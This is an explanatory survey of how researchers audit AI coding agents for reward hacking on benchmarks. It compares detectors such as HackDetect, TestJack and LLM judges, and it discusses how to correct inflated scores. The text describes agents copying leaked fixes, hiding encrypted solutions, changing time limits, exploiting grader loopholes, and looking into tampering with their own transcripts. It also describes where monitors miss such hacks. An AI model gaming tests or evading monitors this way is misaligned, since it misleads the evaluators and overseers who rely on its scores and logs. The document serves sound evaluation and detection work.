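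HackDetect treats the score as misleading because all three links are present: the public commit exposed the answer, the trajectory contains the commands that retrieved it, and the grader accepted a patch that changed exactly those files.

The negative case comes from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. The agent had to write a fast hash join, a database operation that matches rows from two tables. The designers had run a slower version beforehand and stored two values in the task's environment: the expected number of matches and a checksum, a short value for verifying the output. A program that returned those values without doing the join would have taken almost no time.

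The agent wrote a real join and never read the stored values. HackDetect records that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, but not that the agent used it or that the score is misleading. An audit that inspected only the environment would have found the same files and could have wrongly flagged the run as cheating.

Sometimes the saved records don't show whether an agent used a shortcut. In another AutoLab task, the agent had to train a very small neural network to judge positions in a board game, and the agent's environment contained the answers to the final test. Shao and colleagues could not establish whether the agent had used them, so they recorded only that the answers had been exposed.

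### What HackDetect found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of them, and GPT-5.5 was the usual judge. The share of positive findings ranged from 0% to 67.0%.

| Benchmark | Trajectories | Positive | Share | Preselected as suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% | no |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% | no |
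| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 | 21.7% | yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 | 14 | 10.8% | yes |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 | 9.5% | no |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 | 9.4% | yes |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 | 8.7% | no |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | yes |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 | 5.7% | yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 | 4.5% | no |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | no |
| Five other sets | 820 | 0 | 0% | no |

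The two highest rates are weak evidence of how often coding agents cheat. Frontier Science is OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks, and in most of its positive runs the agent found the paper behind the question and copied from it. Its 494 trajectories also include only the runs that passed, out of 960.

AutoLab's 24 positives are tasks that exposed a shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. They include the hash join task, which the agent solved without the shortcut. The 66.7% therefore measures how well the designers protected the tasks.

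The five preselected rows show how often a suspicion was confirmed, but they can't show how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks either. Even on SWE-bench Verified, nearly four in five suspicious runs turned out not to be positive. Rates in the remaining rows, excluding Frontier Science and AutoLab, range from 0% to 9.5%.

To check the judge, people labeled 53 of the Frontier Science trajectories by hand. They found that 38 had copied from the source and 12 had derived the answer honestly. The other three had recalled the answer from memory without using any tools. HackDetect flagged 31 runs, of which 29 were copies:

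precision = 29 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.94, recall = 29 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.76.

HackDetect missed about a quarter of the copies, so the reported number of copied answers on Frontier Science may be too low. Its high precision may not carry over to coding benchmarks, because it wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest derivations, and honest runs are far more common on most coding benchmarks than in this sample. HackDetect also agreed with all 21 human labels on a set of machine-learning tasks. The procedure is supposed to distinguish reading a forbidden file from using it, and that set included runs in which the agent read one but didn't use it.

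### Measuring the inflation

When a comparable score without the shortcut exists, Shao and colleagues calculate how much the shortcut added. They call this the Mislead gap:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it.

The second score can come from repairing the task and running it again, or from honest runs on the same task. The calculation does not use the LLM judge. The OpenLibrary case had no second score, so HackDetect could identify the copying but not measure its effect.

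Five cases had a usable comparison, with gaps ranging from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. Two of the cases come from EdgeBench's developers, whose benchmark lets agents submit repeatedly and learn from the results.

| Case | Shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grader | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Hidden targets inferred from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions | 0.835 |
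| Test case built by Shao and colleagues | Order of the variables gives away which ones cause which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Answer copied from the source paper | 0.447 |

The Frontier Science gap is the least certain because it compares different runs. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403, but an agent that failed to find the paper may also have done worse in other ways.

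These few cases show how large the inflation can be, but they don't establish its usual size, because in each one the shortcut worked and someone had a score to compare it with. The effect across a whole benchmark can be much smaller. When Cursor closed the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 14.1 percentage points.

The measure is also hard to estimate from a single repair task, which an agent either passes or fails. Suppose an agent always passes by copying the fix, and would pass seven of ten attempts without copying. The true gap is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but any one rerun without copying would give a gap of either 0 or 1. An auditor would need many reruns, or many tasks, to get a useful estimate.

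### When the harness supplies the answer

HackDetect judges each run separately, but some shortcuts are easier to recognize across many runs. For example, a harness might begin a run by giving the model a hint that turns out to be exactly right. In a single run, this might look like ordinary project notes. If every task starts with its own perfect hint, the harness developer has probably supplied the answers. Meerkat, another audit system, searches many runs for patterns like this and found harnesses that passed answers to the model.

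Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several problems with entries on its public ranking. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder during setup, which the company called an accident. OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, stored encrypted solutions in its program file, and the company later apologized. An earlier OB-1 entry had changed the time limits. The company said it had not known this was against the rules.

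Terminal-Bench distinguishes cheating by the people who submit an agent from reward hacking by the model, but the distinction can be hard to apply. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes called `AGENTS.md`, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the web and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench lists this as cheating but gave those runs a score of zero, its penalty for reward hacking. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the developer meant the agent to fetch solutions or the model did so on its own.

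Terminal-Bench now requires a trajectory for every passing run and plans to have an agent judge read them all. That should expose downloads like ForgeCode's, but it may miss solutions hidden in an encrypted file, because the harness can use them without leaving a readable copy in the log. To catch these, an auditor would also need the harness's code. Terminal-Bench has automatic checks for altered settings but also relies on other people to report cheating.

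### Judging the patch by repeated votes

The speed benchmark GSO audits runs with HackDetector, which is unrelated to HackDetect and focuses on the submitted code. After a patch passes the correctness and speed tests, HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the human expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short description of what counts as gaming the benchmark (Shetty and Jain, 2025). GPT-5 judges this material several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. GSO's leaderboard uses these verdicts to show adjusted scores.

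The system also reports its confidence:

confidence = votes for the winning verdict ÷ total votes.

If four of five votes classify a patch as a hack, the confidence is 0.8. Repeating the question reduces the effect of an occasional bad answer, but the votes all come from the same model. If GPT-5 misclassifies a patch the same way every time, the result will be wrong with a confidence of 1. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it detected. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it can't reveal hacks the system missed.

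On average, HackDetector classified 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. Most were too crude to reach GSO's target of 95% of the expert's speedup, and hacks that reached it made up only 1% to 5% of attempts. The models date from 2025, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

Some audit verdicts are easy to accept. For example, one of o3's patches added a startup file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

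HackDetector's verdict in another case is more debatable. GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a wrapper that looked up answers in a table of 65,536 entries, one for every possible 16-bit input, so its results for those inputs are correct. HackDetector flagged this as a hack because it sped up only the case that some tests used, while the expert had improved the function itself. But lookup tables are a normal optimization, and whether this one was a hack depends on how much of the function the task asked the agent to improve.

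### Writing a test that the patch fails

A test can provide firmer evidence than a vote, because anyone can run it again. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a system that writes new tests for each patch that has already passed a benchmark. One agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if it meets three conditions:

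- It checks something the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The submitted patch fails it.

The second condition guards against tests that check for incorrect behavior. But a correct patch could still fail a test that the reference solution passes, for example if the test requires the exact wording of an error message. A second agent therefore compares each test with the task description alone and rejects any test that requires something the description doesn't specify.

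Requirements that the description only implies are harder to judge, so TestJack checks how other models handled them. If more than half of the models usually skip such a requirement, TestJack treats the description as unclear and does not count the failure against the patch. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is imperfect, since models may skip a clear requirement just because they expect no test to check it.

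Two examples from DeepSWE show what TestJack can catch. One task required compressed data to be smaller than an earlier version. The agent's patch cut off the end of the data when it was too large, which passed the official length test but made the data unreadable. A test that decompresses the data exposes this. In the other task, a patch for assigning values to parts of a list failed when the new values came from the same list. The official tests used only separate lists.

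The first patch is a shortcut and the second is an ordinary bug, but TestJack rejects both, so its rejection rate measures more than cheating. It rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%), which lowered the share of all attempts counted as solving their task from 50.6% to 33.2%. Most of the rejections, 1,240, came from DeepSWE, where the rejection rate was 43.5%, compared with 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

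The last figure is well below the 19.78% that *SWE-ABS* reported for SWE-bench Verified. The two studies tested different patches, so the figures can't show which method is more accurate. Yao and colleagues argue that *SWE-ABS* can reject valid patches because it derives the expected behavior from the reference solution rather than the task description. If so, false alarms would account for part of the difference.

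Auditing every patch is expensive, so Yao and colleagues tried auditing a few randomly chosen patches per task and running the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, this cost $4,037, about 15% as much as the full audit, and rejected 72.4% of the patches the full audit rejected. However, the full audit rejected only 49.2% of the patches the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. The cheaper version looks useful for deciding which patches to examine, but not for rejecting them by itself.

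### What each audit would miss

TestJack can't reject an exact copy of the reference solution, because it relies only on tests that the reference solution passes. GSO's HackDetector would probably also accept a copy, because the copy would look like the expert's work. HackDetect can find the copying in the trajectory, as it did with OpenLibrary.

TestJack is better than HackDetect at catching honest but incomplete patches. The agent that mishandled list assignment didn't use anything the benchmark had exposed, so HackDetect would have no shortcut to report, but TestJack can produce a test that the patch fails.

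GSO's HackDetector and TestJack could be used to check each other on patches that skip part of the work. In one GSO task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make selecting rows from a dataset faster. Its patch checked only the first, middle and last row numbers to decide whether the rows were consecutive. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it returned rows 0 to 4. HackDetector flagged this as a hack, and a single test with those five numbers would prove the patch wrong, whatever the agent intended.

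TestJack is less suited to detecting false speedups, because a program that returns stored results, like the one that filled its cache during the warm-up, can pass any test that checks only its output. GSO's HackDetector might detect this trick in the code. HackDetect can also compare the code with the benchmark's timing procedure.

If the harness gave the model the answer, the patch may look normal, and neither TestJack nor GSO's HackDetector examines how the agent produced it. HackDetect has a category for information that reached the agent without a search, but can apply it only if the saved trajectory includes what the harness sent. Meerkat works better when the same setup recurs across many runs.

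Solutions recalled from training are the hardest for all four to detect, because the code can be correct and the trajectory shows no retrieval. HackDetect flagged none of the three memorized answers in the hand-labeled sample, and Shao and colleagues treat such answers as outside its scope.

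## How reliable are audits after the fact?

An audit can miss a shortcut or flag an honest run. To measure how often each happens, researchers need runs that they already know did or did not use a shortcut. They have collected such runs by reviewing them by hand, having a model write artificial trajectories, telling agents to cheat and planting shortcuts in the tasks. None of these sets quite matches the runs auditors check in practice.

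### Detectors against human review

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that made cheating easy. It held most of the test cases with their answers and the script that ran the tests, and the agent could edit everything. They kept back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and compared three detectors:

- **Held-out tests** flagged a program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
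- **File-edit detection** flagged any change to the test files.
- **An LLM judge** read the problem and the final program.

People then reviewed the flagged runs. Held-out tests gave both false positives and false negatives for shortcuts. Of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests, four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every test, including the held-out ones, by using a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem.

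File-edit detection flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini CLI, but none of the edits raised a score. In five runs, the agent deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it removed the script's time limit, but its program also passed under the original script.

The judges did best. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking in 308 runs by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It also raised three false alarms, so 10 of its 13 flags were right. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from a group of nine problems whose tests were faulty or accepted only one of several correct answers. People can also disagree about what counts as cheating on such problems.

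These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the unflagged runs, so a hack that every detector missed would usually count as an honest run. Contest programs are also short, and other researchers have found that judges do much worse on SWE-bench tasks. The definition of cheating matters even more than the choice of judge. GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Code's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% if rules of thumb count too.

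### Judging runs together

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a test set of 517 trajectories, 268 with a hack and 249 without, covering 54 types of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories as realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers checked them.

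The detection score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked trajectories and one for honest ones. Random guessing would score about 50% on this set. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged trajectories one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks.

Comparing runs probably helps because an odd step stands out beside runs that don't include it, so the method depends on having honest runs to compare with. The models became better at naming the type of hack as the honest share of a group rose from 25% to 90%, so comparison may help less on a leaky benchmark where most agents copy the answer. It can still work when hacks are rare. Meerkat, the audit system in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues), did better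 than judging each run separately on groups of 10 to 100 runs with at most five hacks.

The detectors in TRACE were good at spotting mechanical exploits such as altered tests, but poor at spotting those that depend on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the work or the agent had openly described the work's weakness.

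*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 5,021 examples from six datasets, including TRACE. Among models with results for every dataset, the best two were right about 93% of the time. However, the best four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long agent trajectories than on the others, and the share of hacks they found was about 25 to 28 points lower. Benchmark audits mostly deal with long trajectories, so the overall accuracy overstates how well these models detect hacks in audits.

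### When the judge sees less

An agent's written reasoning often shows what it is trying to do. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge depends on this reasoning. They told agents to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them, and collected 3,632 successful hacks across 331 tasks. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated how suspicious three versions of each hack looked. It also rated 2,352 honest runs by agents that had not been given that instruction.

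| What the judge saw | AUROC | Hacks found at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The share of hacks found falls by almost half, but the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen hack is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run, falls only slightly. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag too many honest runs to be useful, so it can change little even when an auditor misses many more hacks at the threshold they would choose.

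The first row is probably too favorable. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the reasoning in those trajectories still refers to the instruction to hack, a clue that an agent cheating without being told to wouldn't leave. The other two rows are a better guide to how reliable audits are.

Showing a judge the agent's reasoning doesn't always help. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the AUROC of Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849. The agent's explanations may distract or persuade a weaker judge.

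Even with a full trajectory, an audit may not reliably tell hacks from honest runs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a judge the task description, the trajectory and the result, but no records from outside the agent's environment. The judge was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

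According to *BenchShield*, an auditor also needs the grader's code to see which attempts could affect the score, and the environment's configuration to see whether the shortcut was available.

### Shortcuts planted in advance

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves in *BAITBENCH*, which made it easier to establish whether an agent had used one. Agents had to build prediction models for three kinds of artificial data. Each task had a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one.

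In one task, several rows of data come from the same source, such as a single device, and each source appears in both the training data and the public test. An agent can look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it from the other measurements. The hidden test has only new sources, so the lookup fails there, while a model that predicts from the measurements keeps most of its accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs by seven agents. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs and, on average, classified 57.1% as reward hacking. On the two tasks with numeric answers, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for runs classified as hacks and 0.012 for the others. This difference is not fully independent evidence that the classifications are correct, because the judges had seen both scores.

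The judges agreed least on the third task, where every label is a coin flip and no honest method can reliably beat 50%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 overall but 0.52 on this task. Claude flagged 11.7% of these runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, largely because they allowed for different amounts of luck. Even designers who know what the shortcut is have to decide how large a gain is enough to conclude that a run used it.

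### Why most flags can be wrong

An auditor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on the detector's error rates and also on the base rate, the share of runs that really cheat. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of cheating runs that the detector flags (its recall) and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *rp* ÷ [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

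HackDetect's hand-labeled sample gives a recall of *r* = 29/38 ≈ 0.76 and a false positive rate of *f* = 2/12 ≈ 0.17. Its precision was 0.94, but most of the runs in that sample were copies. More typical base rates are 3.45% and 0.37%, the shares of submissions identified as hacks before and after KernelGuard.

At a cheating rate of 3.45%, 345 of every 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the detector flags 263 of them. It also flags a sixth of the 9,655 honest runs, or 1,609, so 263 of its 1,872 flags (14%) are correct. At a cheating rate of 0.37%, it flags 28 of the 37 cheating runs and about 1,661 honest ones, so 1.7% of its flags are correct.

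Cheating has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but the raw share of flagged runs has fallen only from 18.7% to 16.9%. An evaluator who published that share would miss nearly all of the improvement.

These percentages are very uncertain because the false-alarm rate comes from only 12 honest runs. Two false alarms in 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The share of flags that are correct could therefore be from 5% to 57% if 3.45% of runs involve cheating, or from 0.6% to 12% if 0.37% do.

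The 12 runs were also answers to science questions, and HackDetect seems to raise fewer false alarms elsewhere. It flagged none of the 820 runs in five of the sets that Shao and colleagues audited, where a false-alarm rate of one in six would have produced about 137 flags. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate on those sets is probably below 0.4%. Almost nine in ten flags would then be correct at the higher base rate. But those runs may have been unusually easy to clear, so an auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate on honest runs of the benchmark being audited.

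An audit by METR also shows how much the false-alarm rate matters. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5, using a monitor that missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If those rates hold for all 789 runs, the monitor caught 15 of the 18 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so roughly 30% of the runs it flagged were hacks.

### What a second check adds

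One remedy is to run a second detector and count a run as a hack only if both flag it. Another is to have a person review every flagged run. The table continues the example with HackDetect's rates under two assumptions: the second detector has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent of the first's, and a human reviewer confirms 95% of the real hacks and 1% of the honest runs.

| Procedure | Share of hacks found | Flags right if 3.45% cheat | Flags right if 0.37% cheat |
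|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | 76% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Two independent detectors | 58% | 43% | 7% |
| One detector, then human review | 72.5% | 94% | 62% |

Human review does much better because I assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% for the reviewer.

It also takes a lot of work, since someone has to read 1,872 runs to confirm about 250 hacks. A monitor that points to the decisive step would save much of that time. HackBench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), measures this ability. It numbers every command in a run, and the monitor has to identify which ones were part of a hack.

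Two language models judging the same run probably don't make independent mistakes. Prasad and colleagues had people label 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. With unclear cases excluded, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs (76%). When the two judges agreed, they matched it on 18 of 23 (78%), so the second judge added almost nothing on hard cases. A check that uses different evidence, such as a hidden test or a rerun with the leak closed, is more likely to catch the first judge's mistakes.

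### Three estimates for Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent has to break into a program or examine files to find a secret string. Solutions to many of the puzzles are online. Three audits have produced very different estimates of how often agents cheat on it.

| Audit | Estimate | As a share of | What it counted |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman (CAISI) | 0.3% | All runs | Successes that were due to cheating |
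| Stein and colleagues | 3.4% | Successful runs | Reward hacking, confirmed by hand |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% | Passing runs, neutral prompt | Passes with any sign of cheating |

The different denominators explain only a little of the gap. Under Kouremetis's neutral prompt, cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Stein and colleagues use successful runs as the denominator, as Kouremetis does, yet the two estimates differ elevenfold.

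The models and their web access also differed. CAISI found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by at least nine other models, most of them older. Kouremetis's models included much newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through the command line or Python, while Kouremetis gave agents tools for searching the web and reading pages. Kouremetis's neutral prompt also didn't forbid looking up solutions.

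Kouremetis also used a broader definition of cheating than CAISI, which counted a run only if the cheating led to the success. Under Kouremetis's definition, an agent that looked for a published solution, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself could still count as having cheated.

The audits also searched differently. CAISI averaged the confidence of three reviewer models, and people validated the successful cases. Kouremetis combined a judge with a program that searched for known patterns, had the judge reconsider any disagreements, and left the remaining ones to a person. Stein and colleagues report finding almost four times as many examples as earlier audits, which suggests that the search method matters.

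The higher figure is a better guide to how recent models behave when they have web tools and no rule against using them, but Kouremetis goes too far in calling it the "ground truth". It doesn't show that CAISI overlooked cheating in its own runs. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the auditors would require applying all three methods to the same trajectories.

### What the records can't settle

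A fix memorized in training may leave no trace in the records. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes agents that recalled published patches, and also found leaked material in their workspaces, on a benchmark run by the security company Endor Labs.

Shao and colleagues describe a test case in which an agent was supposed to learn by trial and error which of several options paid best. Instead, the agent worked out the starting value of the benchmark's random number generator, so it knew the best option in every round. Its code looked ordinary and opened no private files, so an auditor could recognize the shortcut only by comparing the code with the way the benchmark generated its data.

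A shortcut may be visible in an agent's trajectory but not in the submitted code. Prasad and colleagues used two judges, and in all 41 coin-flip runs that both classified as hacks, the evidence was in the trajectory. Shao and colleagues conclude that the most common shortcuts are also the easiest to detect, but an audit that missed most of the hard-to-detect shortcuts would produce the same pattern. Those shortcuts may therefore be more common than they appear.

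If a developer releases only a summary of a model's reasoning, the auditor may lose the clues that helped the judge in *Terminal Wrench*. The log may also be wrong. METR (2026) found that agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face had looked into tampering with their own transcripts.

CAISI gave its reviewer models an "other" category for types of cheating not on its list, but the category helps only if the reviewer recognizes the behavior as cheating.

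An audit can be accurate for every benchmark run and still be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Fable 5.2, for example, took far fewer shortcuts when told it was in a benchmark. Cheating also fell sharply under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which included both a notice that the evaluation was monitored and a list of forbidden actions, so it's unclear whether the monitoring or the clearer rules made the difference.

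### When an audit is still useful

An imperfect audit can still establish a minimum amount of cheating, but only if someone checks the cases it flags, because most of them may be false alarms.

Setting an upper limit on the cheating rate requires a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the example with 3.45% cheating, the detector would flag 1,872 of 10,000 runs, and human reviewers would confirm about 266 of those, including 16 by mistake. If the reviewers also read a random 300 of the 8,128 unflagged runs and find three hacks, the 95% interval for the unflagged runs is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 17 to 235 missed hacks. With the confirmed cases added, the total is between 2.8% and 5.0% of all runs. This range covers only shortcuts that reviewers can recognize from the records, so it leaves out most memorized answers.

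Finding a flaw in a benchmark takes much less evidence than estimating a rate, because one confirmed case is enough. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file left accessible by accident. It also found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few tasks in its version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software vulnerabilities. The developers of CVE-Bench had since released a version that closed several such loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

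An auditor looking for flaws can use a detector that raises many false alarms, since each one wastes only a reviewer's time. Accusing a particular agent or developer of cheating requires much stronger evidence, and records complete enough for someone else to check that evidence.

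## How should a score be corrected once shortcuts are found?

An evaluator who finds shortcuts can score the flagged runs as zero, exclude them, rerun the benchmark with the shortcut blocked, or retire the benchmark. These responses can lead to very different scores, as Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro show. The model passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks, or about 637. According to Jain, Cursor's auditor judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 401.

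| Response | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---:|---|
| Leave the score alone | 87.1% | The model would have passed all the flagged tasks honestly |
| Set flagged runs to zero | about 32% | It would have passed none of them |
| Drop flagged runs | about 75% to 95% | It would have passed them as often as the rest |
| Rerun with the routes closed | 73.0% | Closing the routes took away nothing an honest agent needs |
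| Retire the benchmark | none | No correction is good enough |

### What zeroing and dropping get wrong

Counting the 401 flagged passes as failures leaves 236 passes out of 731, or 32%. This lowers the score by 55 points, but blocking the shortcuts lowered it by only 14.1, because the model could solve many of the same tasks without looking up the fix.

Let *H* be the share of all runs that passed without a flag, *F* the share that passed with one, and *q* the fraction of flagged passes that the model would have achieved honestly. Then

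honest score = *H* + *qF*.

Zeroing assumes that *q* is 0. Cursor's figures give *H* = 32.2% and *F* = 54.9%, so a score of 73.0% on the rerun implies

*q* = (73.0 − 32.2) ÷ 54.9 ≈ 0.74.

This assumes the results of all other runs stay the same, which can't be exactly right, but SWE-Bench Pro V2 provides a similar figure. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied the fix on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked, so *q* was about 0.68. Zeroing all the copied solutions would have lowered the model's score by 48 points, while zeroing only the 114 it could not solve with GitHub blocked would have lowered it by 15.6.

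Dropping the flagged runs can raise the score. Cursor's auditor flagged 57% of all trajectories for finding the fix on the web and 9% for taking it from the repository's history. If no trajectory is in both groups, 34% of the runs remain, and about 95% of those passed. If the groups overlap completely, 43% remain, and about 75% of those passed. A higher score is plausible because agents search more on harder tasks, so dropping those runs leaves an easier set. It also leaves a different set for each model, so the models' scores are no longer comparable.

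Both methods also depend on the auditor. If it wrongly flags an honest run, zeroing takes away credit the agent earned. A rerun doesn't use the auditor's verdicts. It also estimates what matters here, the difference between the scores with and without the shortcut, which Shao and colleagues call the Mislead gap.

### When zeroing is reasonable

Zeroing flagged runs does little harm when few of them earned any credit. On GSO, for example, Shetty and Jain (2025) found that most hacks were too crude to reach the required speedup. Those attempts had already failed, so zeroing them doesn't change the score.

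Giving no credit for affected tasks, while still counting them in the denominator, is one of the few ways to correct for memorized answers, since no harness can stop a model from recalling them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this method to base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants. Each model loses credit only for the test examples that had leaked to it. Averaged over 20 benchmark entries, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

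These adjusted scores are best read as lower limits. MiMo-V2.5-Base's highest score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell from 98.78 to 25.76, but the model could almost certainly solve many of the leaked problems without having seen them, because they are easy by current standards. For DeepSeek's model, the lower limit is nearly the same as the original score, so leaked problems can't have inflated the original much.

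Under the rules for its version 2.0 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench penalizes a run with a score of zero if the model exploits a loophole, for instance by finding the solution online. If the company that submitted the agent altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the company can resubmit. It invited QuantFlow, which had uploaded the tests, to resubmit.

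Submitters can challenge the findings of the judge that reads the required trajectories. Terminal-Bench also promised to publish the judge so companies can check their runs before uploading them. That should help honest companies find problems early, but a dishonest company could keep adjusting its agent until the judge stopped flagging it.

Giving a zero to a task solved with a shortcut is a fair penalty if the rules are clear in advance. But the overall score then reflects both skill and willingness to follow the rules, so a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the tasks.

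### What a rerun can and can't measure

Chance affects the result of any rerun. When Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on 642 tasks in two harnesses, its scores were within a point of each other, but it solved 15 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 21 only in Pi. Rerunning only the flagged passes exaggerates the effect of a shortcut, because chance can turn some of those passes into failures but the sample contains no failures to turn into passes. The *q* of 0.68 is therefore probably a little too low.

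Rerunning every task avoids the problem. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark, takes this approach. Dan and colleagues describe how it blocks code-hosting sites, hides test material and revises 102 tasks that public reports or outside audits had identified as faulty. The team checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks.

Blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 171 tasks. If the run covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 27. Daniel Vaughan reports a gap of 21.48 points for GLM-5.2, which is in the same range.

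Even this may be too narrow a repair. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks a list of sites, but an agent may find the fix on an unlisted site. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore audits new attempts after each repair, using the same standard as before. If the new attempts still include unearned passes, the repair was incomplete.

Small differences take more runs to confirm. If Cursor ran each task once in each harness, the 14.1-point drop has a margin of error of at most about four points either way, so it is clearly real. Opus 4.6's loss of less than one point could easily be due to chance.

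Blocking web access can also lower a score by cutting the agent off from documentation it could legitimately use. This seems to matter little for bug repair, since models scored about the same with the network off as when Ludwig and colleagues left it on and told them to work independently. The effect could be much larger on tasks that involve unfamiliar libraries. To measure it, an evaluator could add a third run that blocks access only to the project under repair and its copies.

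### Poolside's corrected scores

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can correct its own results before publishing them. Poolside found that leaked Git history or web searches made all four benchmarks it used for its two coding models vulnerable to some extent. It removed the history from the affected images and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then ran a judge on all of its models' runs, reviewed the results by hand and found no "significant" reward hacking, a description that is hard to interpret without the number of runs the judge flagged.

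Poolside also ran each benchmark four times and reported the average, because technical faults can greatly change the score of a single run. If the runs are independent, averaging four of them halves the random error.

The comparison with other models is less careful. Poolside took most of the other models' scores from their developers' announcements, to avoid putting rivals at a disadvantage in its own setup. Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 52.6% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. If DeepSeek used images that still contained the fixes, copying could explain the whole 3.4-point gap. Poolside also repaired unreliable graders and task environments, which may have raised its own models' scores. Until someone runs both models in the same images, the gap is weak evidence that either model is better.

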